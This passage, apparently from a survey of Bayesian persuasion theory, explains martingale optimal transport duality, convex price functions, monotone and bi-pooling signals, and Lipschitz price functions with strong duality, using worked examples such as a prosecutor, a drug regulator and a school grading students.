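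The modulo signal illustrates how q works. Suppose a planner wants to make the mean distance as large as possible, so that c(x, ω) = −|ω − x|. Since 2(|ω − x| − 1/4)² is never negative,

−|ω − x| ≥ −2(ω − x)² − 1/8 = (2x² − 1/8) − 2ω² + 4x(ω − x).

The functions ζ(x) = 2x² − 1/8, p(ω) = 2ω² and q(x) = 4x thus satisfy the dual constraint and give the lower bound 2(E[x²] − E[ω²]) − 1/8 = −1/4. No signal with posterior means uniform on [1/4, 3/4] can therefore have a mean distance above 1/4, and the modulo signal attains this maximum. Without the martingale constraint, the order-reversing map 3/4 − ω/2 would give a mean distance of 3/8.

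Beiglböck, Henry-Labordère and Penkner prove that the lowest cost equals the highest dual bound whenever c is lower semicontinuous and falls no faster than linearly. They fix q, treat c(x, ω) − q(x)(ω − x) as an ordinary transport cost, and apply Kantorovich's duality. A minimax theorem then lets them swap the order of optimisation over q and over couplings. Under these conditions an optimal coupling exists, but optimal prices may not.

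Their counterexample has a simple reading as a signal. The state is uniform on [0, 2], which they cut into intervals of length 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These fill the line up to π²/6, about 1.64, and one last interval covers the rest. The distribution ν puts the mass of each interval at its midpoint, and the only feasible coupling is the signal that reveals which interval contains the state. With cost −|ω − x|, the price p must equal

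ζ(x) + q(x)(ω − x) + |ω − x|

on the interval with midpoint x and must be at least as large as this function everywhere else. On each interval p therefore has a kink at the midpoint, where its slope rises from q(x) − 1 to q(x) + 1. The slope cannot fall at the border between two intervals, so q rises by at least 2 from each interval to the next. After n intervals the slope is at least of order 2n, while the interval length is 1/n², so p climbs by roughly 2/n on the nth interval. These increments have an infinite sum, and p would have to be infinite on the last interval, which has probability of about 0.18.

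Beiglböck and colleagues concede that the example is rather artificial, since it consists of infinitely many unconnected problems. The problems separate because the integral condition for convex order holds with equality at every border between them. Wherever equality holds, no feasible coupling moves mass across the point, so the receiver learns from any signal with those posterior means which side of the point the state is on. Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi (2015), in *Complete Duality for Martingale Optimal Transport on the Line*, call such points barriers. Their simpler counterexample suggests that optimal prices usually fail to exist when there are barriers and the cost is not smooth.

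Their remedy is to impose the dual inequality only at pairs that some feasible coupling can use. Prices on opposite sides of a barrier then need not fit together. With this change and a slightly broader definition of the dual objective, the primal and dual values agree for every nonnegative measurable reward, and optimal prices exist whenever the value is finite. *Quasi-sure duality for multi-dimensional martingale optimal transport* (2018) extends the remedy to several dimensions under further assumptions. It also cites a proof by Beiglböck, Lim and Obłój that, in one dimension, the original inequality suffices if the cost is twice continuously differentiable and both distributions have bounded support.

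### Three dual problems

A sender with payoff v(x) chooses a joint distribution π of the state and x to maximise ∫ v(x) dπ, subject to the martingale constraint and a marginal of μ0 on states. His choice of π determines ν, the law of x, whereas martingale transport takes ν as given. Fixing ν would leave him nothing to decide, since every coupling with the same ν gives him the same expected payoff, ∫ v dν.

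The dual comes from the same kind of game as Kantorovich's. The sender chooses any nonnegative π, and a price-setter, who now chooses p and q, pays him

∫ v(x) dπ + ∫ p dμ0 − ∫ p(ω) dπ + ∫ q(x)(ω − x) dπ.

If the price-setter moves first, he must keep v(x) + q(x)(ω − x) − p(ω) at or below zero for every pair, and the sender can then do no better than ∫ p dμ0. The dual problem is thus to minimise ∫ p dμ0 subject to

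p(ω) ≥ v(x) + q(x)(ω − x) for every x and ω.

The potential ζ no longer appears because the sender has no fixed number of receivers to bring to each posterior mean. In the mines-and-factories story, ζ(x) is the price of ore at a factory that needs a fixed quantity. All three problems in the table below minimise a cost, so the sender's cost is −v(x).

| Problem | What every plan must satisfy | Dual constraint, for all x and ω | Dual objective |
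|---|---|---|---|
| Classical transport | Given laws of ω and x | ζ(x) − p(ω) ≤ c(x, ω) | Maximise ∫ ζ dν − ∫ p dμ0 |
| Martingale transport | Given laws of ω and x; E[ω given x] = x | ζ(x) − p(ω) + q(x)(ω − x) ≤ c(x, ω) | Maximise ∫ ζ dν − ∫ p dμ0 |
| Persuasion | Given law of ω; E[ω given x] = x | −p(ω) + q(x)(ω − x) ≤ −v(x) | Minimise ∫ p dμ0 |

The freedom to choose ν also makes it easier to guarantee that optimal prices exist. *Persuasion and Matching* contrasts its dual, which always has a solution under the paper's assumptions, with the martingale dual, which may have none. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that when v is Lipschitz, q can be chosen so that |q| never exceeds the Lipschitz constant of v, which keeps slopes from building up as they do in the counterexample above.

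### Why the price function is convex

For a given q, the cheapest admissible price is

p(ω) = sup over x of [v(x) + q(x)(ω − x)].

Each function inside the brackets is affine in ω, so p is convex. Setting x = ω shows that p(ω) ≥ v(ω) wherever ω is itself a possible posterior mean. The formula also makes p a c-convex function, with factory price zero everywhere and cost

c(x, ω) = −v(x) − q(x)(ω − x).

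In ordinary transport the cost function is given. Here it contains the multiplier q, which we have to find together with p. Once q is known, an optimal signal sends each state only to posterior means that attain the supremum. The pairs (x, ω) with this property form the contact set.

On an interval of states, q can be eliminated altogether. Take any convex function p of bounded slope that is nowhere below v, and let q(x) be the slope of a line that touches the graph of p from below at x. Then

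v(x) + q(x)(ω − x) ≤ p(x) + q(x)(ω − x) ≤ p(ω),

so p is admissible. The sender's dual problem is therefore to find the convex function above v with the smallest average under the prior. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that the version with q and the version with a convex function certify the same optimal signals, and they extend both to several dimensions.

The multiplier has a simple value where everything is differentiable. If an optimal signal sends ω to an interior x, then x maximises v(x) + q(x)(ω − x), and so

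v′(x) + q′(x)(ω − x) − q(x) = 0.

Averaging over the states in the pool removes the middle term and leaves q(x) = v′(x), so the multiplier at a message the signal uses is the sender's marginal gain from a higher posterior mean.

In the prosecutor's problem, v jumps, so we must find q directly. The price function is p(ω) = 2ω, as before. With q(x) = 2 for every x, the dual constraint is 2ω ≥ v(x) + 2(ω − x), which simplifies again to v(x) ≤ 2x. The dual value is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

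These prices measure what the prosecutor could gain from small changes. If the guilty made up 31 percent of defendants instead of 30, he could convict the extra one percent together with an equal number of innocent defendants. Convictions would rise by two percentage points, so p(1) = 2. An extra innocent defendant adds nothing, since some innocent defendants already go free. The multiplier at x = 1/2 measures the prosecutor's gain from relaxing the judge's demand for evidence. Suppose she would still convict if ∫ (ω − 1/2) dπ over the convicted group were −0.01 instead of 0. Convicting an additional 2 percent of defendants, all innocent, would lower the integral by 0.01 and raise convictions by 0.02, so the multiplier is 2.

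The martingale constraint still matters once the prices are known. With q(0) = 2, the dual inequality also holds with equality at x = 0 and ω = 1, but no signal can send a guilty defendant a message that makes the judge certain of innocence. A coupling is optimal if it uses only the contact set and satisfies E[ω | x] = x.

### A price that sellers must accept

In some markets the receiver learns from other people's behaviour as well as from the message. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025, preliminary draft) studies sellers who know the quality ω of their goods and whose production costs increase with quality. A designer commits to a public signal, and competing buyers then pay the expected quality of the goods on offer. Sellers whose costs exceed the price withdraw, and buyers account for this.

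Suppose three quarters of sellers have quality 0 and cost 1/8, and the rest have quality 1 and cost 1/2. One message goes to 7/9 of the low-quality sellers and 1/3 of the high-quality ones, and its posterior mean is 1/8. At that price the high-quality sellers leave, so buyers infer that quality is 0 and none of this group trades. The other message has posterior mean 1/2, and everyone who receives it trades. In total, a third of all sellers trade. Revealing the high-quality sellers in the first group would let them trade at a price of 1 and raise the share to 5/12. Pooling all the high-quality sellers with an equal number of low-quality ones at a price of 1/2 would raise it further, to half of all sellers.

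Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras show that the designer loses nothing by using only signals whose posterior mean x is also the market price whenever trade occurs. Every seller in the pool must then be willing to sell at x. This extra constraint adds a second multiplier m(x) to the dual, which enters the inequality for p(ω) only at pairs (ω, x) where a seller of quality ω would refuse the price x. Since m does not enter the dual objective, the price-setter can make it as negative as he likes at those pairs, so in effect the inequality has to hold only for the remaining pairs, much as in the remedy for barriers.

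They solve the case in which trade is efficient only above some quality level and the designer wants to maximise the volume of trade, possibly with different weights on different sellers. The optimal signal is unique if the weight on a seller, divided by his distance x − ω below the mean, rises with ω among inefficient sellers. This signal reveals the lowest qualities, who do not trade. It pairs the lowest remaining quality with the highest, the next lowest with the next highest, and so on, and the price for each pair equals the cost of its better seller. The standard theorems on dual solutions do not apply because the designer's payoff has a step, so they derive a candidate from complementary slackness and then construct dual prices that prove it optimal.

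### A receiver who already has information

Sorokin keeps the sender's payoff general and restricts the coupling through the receiver's earlier information. Let x₀ be the receiver's initial posterior mean and x the final one. The lower bound on the marginal law of x yields a martingale coupling of x₀ with x, and the upper bound yields one of x with ω. One can always join these couplings at x, but the resulting joint distribution of x₀ and ω may differ from the one that describes what the receiver initially knew.

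In one of Sorokin's examples, the state is uniform on [0, 1]. The receiver initially sees L if the state is below 2/5 and H if it is above 3/5, and a fair coin decides in between. Her initial mean is therefore 0.26 after L and 0.74 after H. Suppose the target is a final mean of 1/4 or 3/4 with equal odds. This target passes both tests. Moving from 0.26 to 1/4 with probability 0.98 and to 3/4 with probability 0.02 preserves the mean, as does the mirror-image step from 0.74, and revealing which half contains the state would produce the target for an uninformed receiver. But a receiver who saw L knows that the state is at most 3/5, so her final mean cannot be 3/4. All such receivers would have to end at 1/4, which is impossible because their final means must average 0.26.

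The correct constraint applies separately at each x₀, with the receiver's belief at x₀ serving as the prior. When the sender's payoff is v(x), he can therefore solve one ordinary persuasion problem for each initial mean, each with its own price function. If he instead optimises over all distributions between the two bounds, he obtains an upper limit on his payoff. For a state with positive density, this limit is exact for every continuous v if and only if the receiver starts with interval information.

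That exception is useful when payoffs do not separate, as in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and revenue therefore depends on how the bids compare. The seller can then choose the distribution of bids directly. With three bidders who initially know nothing about their own valuations, Sorokin finds that the seller should let each bidder learn her valuation if it is in the lowest quarter of the distribution and pool all higher valuations. If bidders already know whether they are in the top quarter, the seller should reveal the lowest three-eighths of valuations, pool the next three-eighths, and tell bidders in the top quarter nothing more.

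## A convex price function for one-dimensional states, 2016 to 2023

When the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the sender's payoff v depends only on the posterior mean, a single convex function on [0, 1], called the price function, is enough to prove that a signal is optimal. Economists found this test between 2016 and 2020, and by 2023 they had worked out which kinds of signal can be optimal.

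### Drawing a signal as a curve

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, represented a signal by the integral that appears in the definition of convex order. If F is the distribution function of the posterior mean, let

J(t) = ∫₀ᵗ F(s) ds.

F never decreases, so J is convex. Its slope at t is the probability that the posterior mean is at most t. J has a kink at each posterior mean that occurs with positive probability, and it is straight wherever no posterior means fall. The highest curve is the integral of the prior's distribution function, which comes from full disclosure, and the lowest is max(0, t − m), which comes from no disclosure, where m is the prior mean. The feasible curves are exactly the convex functions between these two.

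When the payoff has a single step, the graph alone is enough to solve the problem. In the earlier drug example, quality is uniform on [0, 1], so the ceiling is t²/2 and the floor is max(0, t − 1/2). The company earns 1 if the regulator approves the drug, which she now does when expected quality is at least 3/4. The probability of approval is one minus the slope of J just to the left of 3/4, so the company wants this slope to be as small as possible. Since J is convex, at most 1/8 at t = 1/2, and at least 1/4 at t = 3/4, the slope is at least (1/4 − 1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2, and the probability of approval is at most 1/2. Pooling all qualities above 1/2 attains this bound. The resulting curve follows the ceiling up to 1/2 and then the tangent at that point, which meets the floor at 3/4.

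For a general payoff there is no single slope to minimise. If v is twice differentiable, integrating by parts twice gives

∫ v dν = v(1) − (1 − m)v′(1) + ∫ v″(t) J(t) dt,

and only the last term depends on the signal. The sender wants a high curve where v is convex and a low one where v is concave. Since J must itself be convex, he usually cannot have both, and the difficulty lies in finding the best compromise.

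### Budgets and joint distributions

Kolotilin treated the choice of a signal as a linear programme, and his introductory example shows how prices enter. A school wants an employer to hire its student, who is good with probability 0.2. The employer interviews the student, and the result is correct with probability a. She hires if she then thinks the student is good with probability at least 1/2. The school needs only three grades. Grade A persuades her whatever the interview result, so a fraction a of A students must be good. Grade B persuades her only after a good interview, so a fraction 1 − a of B students must be good. Grade C goes only to bad students, whom she never hires.

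A student with grade B does well in the interview with probability 2a(1 − a). The school therefore maximises

Pr(A) + 2a(1 − a) Pr(B) subject to a Pr(A) + (1 − a) Pr(B) = 0.2.

The constraint works like a budget because the school has a limited supply of good students to divide between grades. Grade A yields 1/a hires per good student and grade B yields 2a, so the school switches from A to B when the interview's accuracy a passes 1/√2, or about 0.71. Above a = 0.8, giving everyone a B would leave good students to spare, so the school mixes A and B. If a = 0.6, a good student is worth 5/3 hires and the school places a third of its students. The price function is p(ω) = 5ω/3, with ω = 1 for a good student and 0 for a bad one. Oddly, after the switch, the probability of a hire rises from 0.28 to 0.32 as the interview becomes more accurate, from a = 0.71 to 0.8. The employer's gain falls to zero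 at the switch, because the school then leaves her indifferent about everyone she hires.

With a continuum of states, each state needs its own price. Kolotilin's general programme chooses the joint distribution of messages and states, and its dual variables are the p and q of the previous section. He states that a signal is optimal if and only if some p and q satisfy the dual inequality everywhere, with equality at the pairs the signal uses. The "if" part follows from weak duality. The "only if" part requires optimal multipliers to exist, and *Persuasion and Matching* pointed out in 2025 that Kolotilin's proof of this did not fully justify taking q to be bounded. The paper closed the gap, under slightly different assumptions, by obtaining p from the dual problem over beliefs and showing that every such p has a corresponding bounded q. Kolotilin's results for posterior means are unaffected,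 because his v has a bounded slope there and Dworczak and Kolotilin's bound on q applies.

### The four conditions

Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, replaced the pair p and q with one function. Let ν be the distribution of the posterior mean under some signal. The signal is optimal if there is a function p on [0, 1] such that:

1. p is convex;
2. p(x) ≥ v(x) for every x;
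3. p(x) = v(x) at every posterior mean x that the signal induces;
4. p is affine on every pool, that is, on the shortest interval containing the pool. Equivalently, p has the same average under ν as under the prior.

The proof uses each condition once. For any other feasible distribution ν′,

∫ v dν′ ≤ ∫ p dν′ ≤ ∫ p dμ0 = ∫ p dν = ∫ v dν.

The steps use the second, first, fourth and third conditions, in that order. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) stresses that this kind of argument needs no theorem about the existence of prices, since exhibiting a p that works is enough. The two forms of the fourth condition are equivalent by Jensen's inequality. Within each pool, the average of a convex p is at least its value at the mean, and the two are equal only if p is straight across the pool.

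Dworczak and Martini interpret the conditions through a market that they call a persuasion economy. The sender owns the states, in the proportions given by the prior, and sells them at prices p(ω). He spends the proceeds on posterior means, each of which costs p(x) and is worth v(x) to him. A firm buys states, pools them and sells the resulting means. Because p is convex, a pool with mean x costs at least p(x) to assemble, so the firm cannot make a profit. It breaks even on the pools it produces, where p is affine. No posterior mean is worth more to the sender than it costs, and those he buys are worth exactly their price. The test for optimality is then a version of the first welfare theorem, which says that a competitive equilibrium is efficient.

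They obtained p as a multiplier on the integral condition. Attach a weight λ(t) ≥ 0 to the requirement that J(t) not exceed the ceiling at t. Now J(t) is the average of max(0, t − x) under ν, and the ceiling is the average of max(0, t − ω) under the prior. Adding the weighted slack in all these constraints to the sender's payoff therefore gives

The Lagrangian for the sender's problem is ∫ v dν + ∫ p dμ0 − ∫ p dν, where p(x) is ∫ λ(t) max(0, t − x) dt plus an affine function.

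The affine part is the multiplier on the requirement that the two means agree. The weights are nonnegative, so p is convex, and its second derivative at t is λ(t). The price function can therefore bend only where J touches the ceiling. J touches the ceiling at t exactly when no pool contains states on both sides of t, which is the fourth condition again.

### Prices for a threshold

In the drug example, the price function is

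p(ω) = max(0, 4ω − 2).

The price function p is convex. It is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 from 3/4 upwards, so it is never below v. The optimal signal pools [1/2, 1], which gives a posterior mean of 3/4, where p and v both equal 1. If the signal reveals each state below 1/2, the other posterior means are those states, where p and v are both 0. On [1/2, 1], p is linear. Its average under the prior is the integral of 4ω − 2 from 1/2 to 1, which is 1/2, and the probability of approval is also 1/2. Full disclosure gives an approval probability of 1/4, and no disclosure gives 0.

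As in the prosecutor's problem, each price measures the gain from a little extra mass at that state. Quality 0.6 is 0.15 below the threshold and quality 1/2 is 0.25 below it, so each extra unit of mass at 0.6 displaces 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 units at 1/2. The net gain per unit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is p(0.6).

The only kink in p is at 1/2, where the slope rises by 4. If the ceiling there were higher by a small amount δ, the geometric bound on approvals would rise from 1/2 to 1/2 + 4δ. Below 1/2, p is flat and v is zero, so the company is indifferent between revealing those states, pooling them all and pooling some of them.

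### When the prices exist

Dworczak and Kolotilin note that sufficiency requires only that v be bounded and measurable, so the test applies to payoffs with jumps. The converse, that an optimal signal always has a price function, is needed to show that no better signal was overlooked or to derive general properties of optimal signals. Dworczak and Martini proved the converse under regularity conditions on v, using several approximations and methods for optimisation under stochastic-dominance constraints, such as convex order.

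Dizdar and Kovac (2020), in *A simple proof of strong duality in the linear persuasion problem*, gave a shorter proof under slightly weaker assumptions. They first show directly that an optimal price function exists. Then they exchange the roles of the two problems, so that choosing the prices is the original problem and choosing a signal is its dual. To see why this works, attach a nonnegative measure ν to the constraint p ≥ v. The price-setter then minimises

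∫ p dμ0 + ∫ (v − p) dν

over all convex functions p. He can drive this to minus infinity unless every convex function has a weakly smaller average under ν than under μ0. The only useful multipliers are therefore the distributions below the prior in convex order, and for each of them the minimum is ∫ v dν, the sender's payoff. Dworczak and Kolotilin describe Dizdar and Kovac's condition as the most permissive one found for one-dimensional states.

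Without some condition, an optimal continuous price function may not exist. Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1] and the sender receives 1 if the posterior mean is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. No signal produces that mean with positive probability, so the sender's value is 0. A continuous convex p above v must satisfy p(1) ≥ 1, so its average is positive. That average can be arbitrarily close to 0 if p rises from 0 to 1 only just before the endpoint, so the infimum over prices equals the sender's value but is not attained.

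### Monotone partitions

The signal in the drug example is a monotone partition, which divides the states into intervals and single points and reveals which of them contains the true state. Such a signal never randomises, and a higher state never produces a lower posterior mean. These properties matter in practice. A bank regulator, for example, would find it hard to justify giving a weaker bank a better stress-test grade.

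Kolotilin characterised when the best signal pools the lowest states, reveals the middle ones and pools the highest, where any of the three groups may be empty. His conditions can be stated in terms of a candidate p that equals the tangent to v at the pool's mean on each pool, and v itself on the revealed states. The signal is optimal if and only if this p is continuous, convex and nowhere below v. Full disclosure is optimal exactly when v is convex, meaning that the sender never does better by pooling two states than by revealing them. No disclosure is optimal exactly when v is nowhere above its tangent at the prior mean.

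Suppose a receiver acts when her private threshold is at most x, her expectation of the state. The threshold has density 6r(1 − r) on [0, 1], and the state is uniform on the same interval. She then acts with probability v(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which is convex below 1/2 and concave above. Full disclosure and no disclosure both give the sender 1/2. The sender does better by revealing the states below a cutoff s and pooling the rest, whose mean is (1 + s)/2. At the best cutoff, the tangent to v at that mean meets v at s, which gives s = 1/4. The price function equals v up to 1/4 and the tangent at 5/8 above that. The tangent minus v is 2(x − 5/8)²(x − 1/4), which is never negative on the pool. This disclosure rule raises the probability of action to about 0.526. Kolotilin shows that when v′ has a single peak, the optimum has this form unless full or no disclosure is best.

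A monotone partition is not always optimal. Under the fourth condition, p is straight across a pool, and if a straight stretch of p touches v at two separate points, the sender may need both as posterior means. Dworczak and Martini rule this out with a condition called affine closure. It requires that whenever a line lies on or above v over an interval, the line touches v at only one point or along one segment strictly inside the interval, if it touches v there at all.

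If this holds, prices exist, and the prior has no atoms, then some monotone partition is optimal. Let I be a maximal interval on which p is affine. An optimal signal never pools states in I with states outside it, so the states in I produce posterior means in I, all at points where p touches v. The points in I where p touches v form a single point or a segment, so they include the average of these means, which equals the average of the states in I. The sender therefore loses nothing by pooling all of I. Every optimal signal reveals all states outside such intervals.

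### Two messages from one interval

Let the state be uniform on [0, 1] again, and suppose the sender receives 1 if the posterior mean is 0.3 or 0.7 and nothing otherwise. In a monotone partition, the pool with mean 0.3 must be an interval centred at 0.3, and the pool with mean 0.7 an interval centred at 0.7. The two intervals cannot overlap, so their half-lengths add up to at most 0.4 and their total probability is at most 0.8. The intervals [0.1, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.9] attain this bound.

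A different signal gives the sender a payoff of 1. He sends one message when the state is between 0.05 and 0.55 and another otherwise. The mean state is 0.3 given the first message and 0.7 given the second. The constant price p = 1 satisfies all four conditions, so the signal is optimal, which also follows directly from the fact that the payoff never exceeds 1. The second message pools the states below 0.05 with those above 0.55, which lowers its mean from 0.775 to 0.7.

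Ordinary step payoffs can lead to the same pattern. Suppose a drug earns 1 if its expected quality is at least 1/2, which allows hospital use, and 2 if it is at least 3/4, which allows general sale. Under a monotone partition the company earns at most 1. The price function p(ω) = max(0, 4ω − 1) shows that the maximum is 9/8, because it touches the payoff at both 1/2 and 3/4 and its average is 9/8. To earn this, the company assigns qualities between 5/16 and 11/16 to hospital use, and those above 11/16 or between 1/4 and 5/16 to general sale. The two groups have the same size, and their means are 1/2 and 3/4. The drugs between 1/4 and 5/16 go to general sale because adding them to the hospital group would pull its mean below 1/2.

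Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling*, define a bi-pooling distribution as the distribution of posterior means that results from choosing a collection of disjoint intervals, revealing every state outside them, and turning each interval into at most two posterior means. They prove that every persuasion problem in which the state lies in an interval and the payoff depends on the posterior mean has an optimal bi-pooling distribution. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, had obtained the same characterisation as part of a broader study of monotone functions ordered by majorization, the counterpart of convex order for such functions. Their later survey, also titled *Extreme Points and Majorization* (2026), gives simpler proofs and also covers auctions and optimal stopping.

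Both proofs start from the fact that the set of feasible distributions is convex and compact and the sender's payoff is linear in ν. If v is upper semicontinuous (it may jump up at a point but not down), the payoff is maximal at some extreme point, a distribution that is not the average of two other feasible ones. Suppose the signal puts mass at three posterior means x₁ < x₂ < x₃ within a stretch where J stays below the ceiling. One can move a little mass from x₂ to x₁ and x₃ without changing the overall mean, or make the opposite move. Both changes are feasible because J has room to move in either direction. The original distribution is the average of the two resulting distributions, so it is not an extreme point. With only two posterior means, no such move exists because the overall mean determines how much mass each receives.

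Not every pair of means is feasible. Suppose a signal splits the states in an interval into two groups, one with mass w and mean x₁, the other with the remaining mass and a higher mean x₂. The first group's mean is lowest when it consists of the lowest states in the interval, so x₁ must be at least the mean of the lowest states with total mass w. Because the mass-weighted average of x₁ and x₂ must equal the interval's mean, this condition is also sufficient. If it holds with equality, the groups are adjacent intervals and the signal is a monotone partition. In the example with means 0.3 and 0.7, the lowest half of the states has mean 0.25, so 0.3 is feasible.

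*Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* also proves that every bi-pooling distribution is the unique solution of some persuasion problem, so no sharper theorem can remove the non-monotone cases. Price functions suggest how to build such a problem when the prior has no atoms. The construction starts with a convex p that is affine on each chosen interval, strictly convex elsewhere, and kinked wherever two intervals meet. The function v equals p at the desired posterior means and lies below it everywhere else. Any optimal signal must then reveal the states where p is strictly convex, and on each interval it can use only the one or two posterior means where v equals p.

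The description is even simpler when the receiver has finitely many actions. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) shows that if she has m actions, some optimal signal induces at most m posterior means. Finitely many intervals then cover the state space, and on each one the sender either pools all the states or induces two means. Most of that paper concerns multidimensional states, where optimal pools are harder to describe.

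### A floor under disclosure

The floor max(0, t − m) is the curve for a signal that reveals nothing, which a law or contract may forbid. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) studies all convex functions that lie between a given convex floor and ceiling and whose slopes stay within given bounds. The curves J are the special case with slopes between 0 and 1. The floor rises if a regulator requires a signal to be at least as informative as some minimum, and the ceiling falls if privacy rules limit what the signal may reveal.

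An extreme point of such a set again corresponds to a countable collection of intervals. The function is a straight segment on each interval and follows the floor or the ceiling everywhere else. Each segment must be tangent to the ceiling, have the steepest or flattest slope allowed, or join two points below the ceiling, each of which lies on the floor or next to a segment tangent to the ceiling. Bi-pooling already produces segments of the third kind, because J is straight between the two posterior means of an interval. A minimum requirement adds functions that follow the raised floor or have segments ending on it. Without such a requirement, the theorem reduces to the result of Kleiner and colleagues.

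Augias and Uhe also give sufficient conditions for a proposed extreme point to be optimal. The conditions apply to a signed measure that represents the designer's marginal incentives, which for persuasion is v″ in the formula for ∫ v dν above. They can be checked separately on each cell of a partition built from the intervals. Augias and Uhe use these conditions to show that when v is first convex and then concave, a stricter minimum shrinks the pool at the top.

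For example, with v(x) = 3x² − 2x³ and a uniform state, a sender who faces no disclosure requirement pools all states above 1/4. If he must disclose at least as much as a signal that reveals whether the state is above or below 1/2, his options narrow. That signal's curve touches the ceiling at 1/2, so every permitted curve passes through the same point, and no permitted pool contains states on both sides of 1/2. The sender therefore reveals the lower half, where v is convex, and pools the upper half, where v is concave. The probability of action falls from 0.526 to 0.516.

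If the minimum is a requirement on the distribution of posterior means, the two bounds describe the feasible set exactly. If it instead represents what the receiver already knows, the bounds can allow distributions that are not feasible, as Sorokin found, though they are exact in this example.

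## Lipschitz price functions and strong duality, 2019 to 2025

The convex price functions found between 2016 and 2023 apply when the state is a number and the sender cares only about its posterior mean. In *The persuasion duality*, which circulated as a draft from 2019 and appeared in 2024, Dworczak and Kolotilin remove both restrictions. The state may be a point in any compact metric space, for example a closed and bounded set of vectors, where ρ(ω, ω′) is the distance between two states. The sender's payoff may be any bounded, upper semicontinuous function V(μ) of the receiver's whole belief. The dual problem is to choose a price p(ω) for each state so as to

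minimise ∫ p dμ0 subject to ∫ p dμ ≥ V(μ) for every belief μ.

We need to prove that the infimum of the cost of such prices equals the sender's best payoff, and that some price function attains it. The first always holds, but the second can fail when there are infinitely many states.

### A producer and a wholesaler

Dworczak and Kolotilin interpret the persuasion problem and its dual using David Gale's theory of linear production. The states are raw materials, and the prior is a producer's stock of them. Each belief μ is a production process that uses states in the proportions μ and earns V(μ) per unit. A signal is a production plan that uses up the whole stock. In the dual, a wholesaler offers to buy the stock at prices p(ω). The producer is willing to sell everything if no process earns more than its materials would sell for at these prices, which is the dual constraint. The wholesaler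 looks for the cheapest offer that satisfies this constraint.

In the prosecutor's problem, a process that uses equal amounts of guilty and innocent defendants earns one conviction per unit, and a process that uses only innocent defendants earns nothing. At the prices found earlier, 2 for the guilty and 0 for the innocent, each process earns what its materials are worth.

This interpretation extends to senders who face other constraints. In their 2019 draft, Dworczak and Kolotilin suppose that each belief μ also uses an amount g(μ) of another factor, and that the sender has only c of it on average. This factor has its own price P ≥ 0. The wholesaler now pays ∫ p dμ0 + Pc, and process μ costs ∫ p dμ + P·g(μ). The construction works for any finite number of such constraints.

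### Measuring the distance between beliefs

Everything else depends on how one measures the distance between two beliefs. Dworczak and Kolotilin use the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm. For a measure m, which may have negative mass in places, it is

‖m‖ = |m(Ω)| + sup { ∫ φ dm : φ is 1-Lipschitz and φ(ω₀) = 0 },

where Ω is the set of states and ω₀ is any fixed state. If m is the difference of two beliefs, the first term is zero. The second is then the lowest mean distance at which one can transport one belief to the other, by the duality formula for Monge's cost. Being certain that the state is 0.50 and being certain that it is 0.51 are therefore 0.01 apart. Under the total variation norm, which adds up differences in probability, these two beliefs are as far apart as any two beliefs can be.

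With this norm, the continuous linear functions of a belief are exactly the averages of Lipschitz functions of the state. Let H be a continuous linear function, and let p(ω) be its value at δ_ω, the belief that is certain of ω. Continuity means that |H(m)| ≤ L‖m‖ for some constant L, so

|p(ω) − p(ω′)| = |H(δ_ω − δ_ω′)| ≤ L·ρ(ω, ω′),

and p is Lipschitz. Finitely many point masses can approximate any measure in this norm, so H(m) = ∫ p dm for every m. In the other direction, take any Lipschitz p. The integral ∫ p dm equals p(ω₀)·m(Ω) plus the integral of p − p(ω₀), and the norm bounds both terms, so the integral is continuous in m. A price function is thus the same thing as a hyperplane over the set of beliefs. The total variation norm, Dworczak and Kolotilin note, has no comparably tractable family of linear functions.

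### No duality gap

The sender's best payoff at prior μ is V̂(μ), where V̂ is the concave closure of V. By weak duality, admissible prices cost at least V̂(μ0). Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that an optimal signal always exists and that the infimum of the cost over admissible prices equals V̂(μ0).

The main tool is the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, which implies that an upper semicontinuous concave function is the lower envelope of the continuous affine functions above it. V̂ is concave because, when the prior is a mixture of two priors, the sender can mix the signals that are optimal for each. The continuous affine functions correspond to the Lipschitz prices. An affine function that lies above V also lies above V̂, because V̂ consists of averages of V. The lower envelope at μ0 is therefore the value of the dual problem.

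This argument needs V̂ to be upper semicontinuous. If V is Lipschitz, V̂ is Lipschitz too, by a result proved below. A general V can be approximated from above by a decreasing sequence of Lipschitz payoffs. Prices that are admissible for a higher payoff are also admissible for V, so they cost at least V̂(μ0). The optimal signals for the higher payoffs have a subsequence that converges to a signal for the original problem, and the value of this signal is at least the limit of their values, so there is no duality gap.

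### Bounded steepness

Suppose that some price function p does reach the infimum. Its average under μ0 is V̂(μ0), and its average under any other prior μ is at least V̂(μ). Hence

V̂(μ) ≤ V̂(μ0) + ∫ p d(μ − μ0) for every μ.

Geometrically, p is a hyperplane that touches the graph of V̂ at the prior and lies on or above it elsewhere, and p(ω) is its height at the belief δ_ω. The same prices therefore give an upper bound on the sender's payoff under other priors. In the prosecutor's problem, the bound is exact for a prior of 0.4, where it equals 0.8. For a prior of 0.6 it is 1.2, although the probability of conviction cannot exceed 1.

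With finitely many states, each of positive probability, a supporting hyperplane that defines prices always exists. With infinitely many states, every prior is on the boundary of the set of beliefs. From the uniform prior on [0, 1], for instance, moving even slightly in the direction away from δ_ω would put negative mass on ω. At a boundary point the only supporting hyperplane may be vertical, like the tangent to √x at zero, and a vertical hyperplane defines no prices.

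Dworczak and Kolotilin show that an optimal price function exists if and only if V̂ has bounded steepness at the prior, meaning that for some constant L,

V̂(μ) − V̂(μ0) ≤ L‖μ − μ0‖ for every μ.

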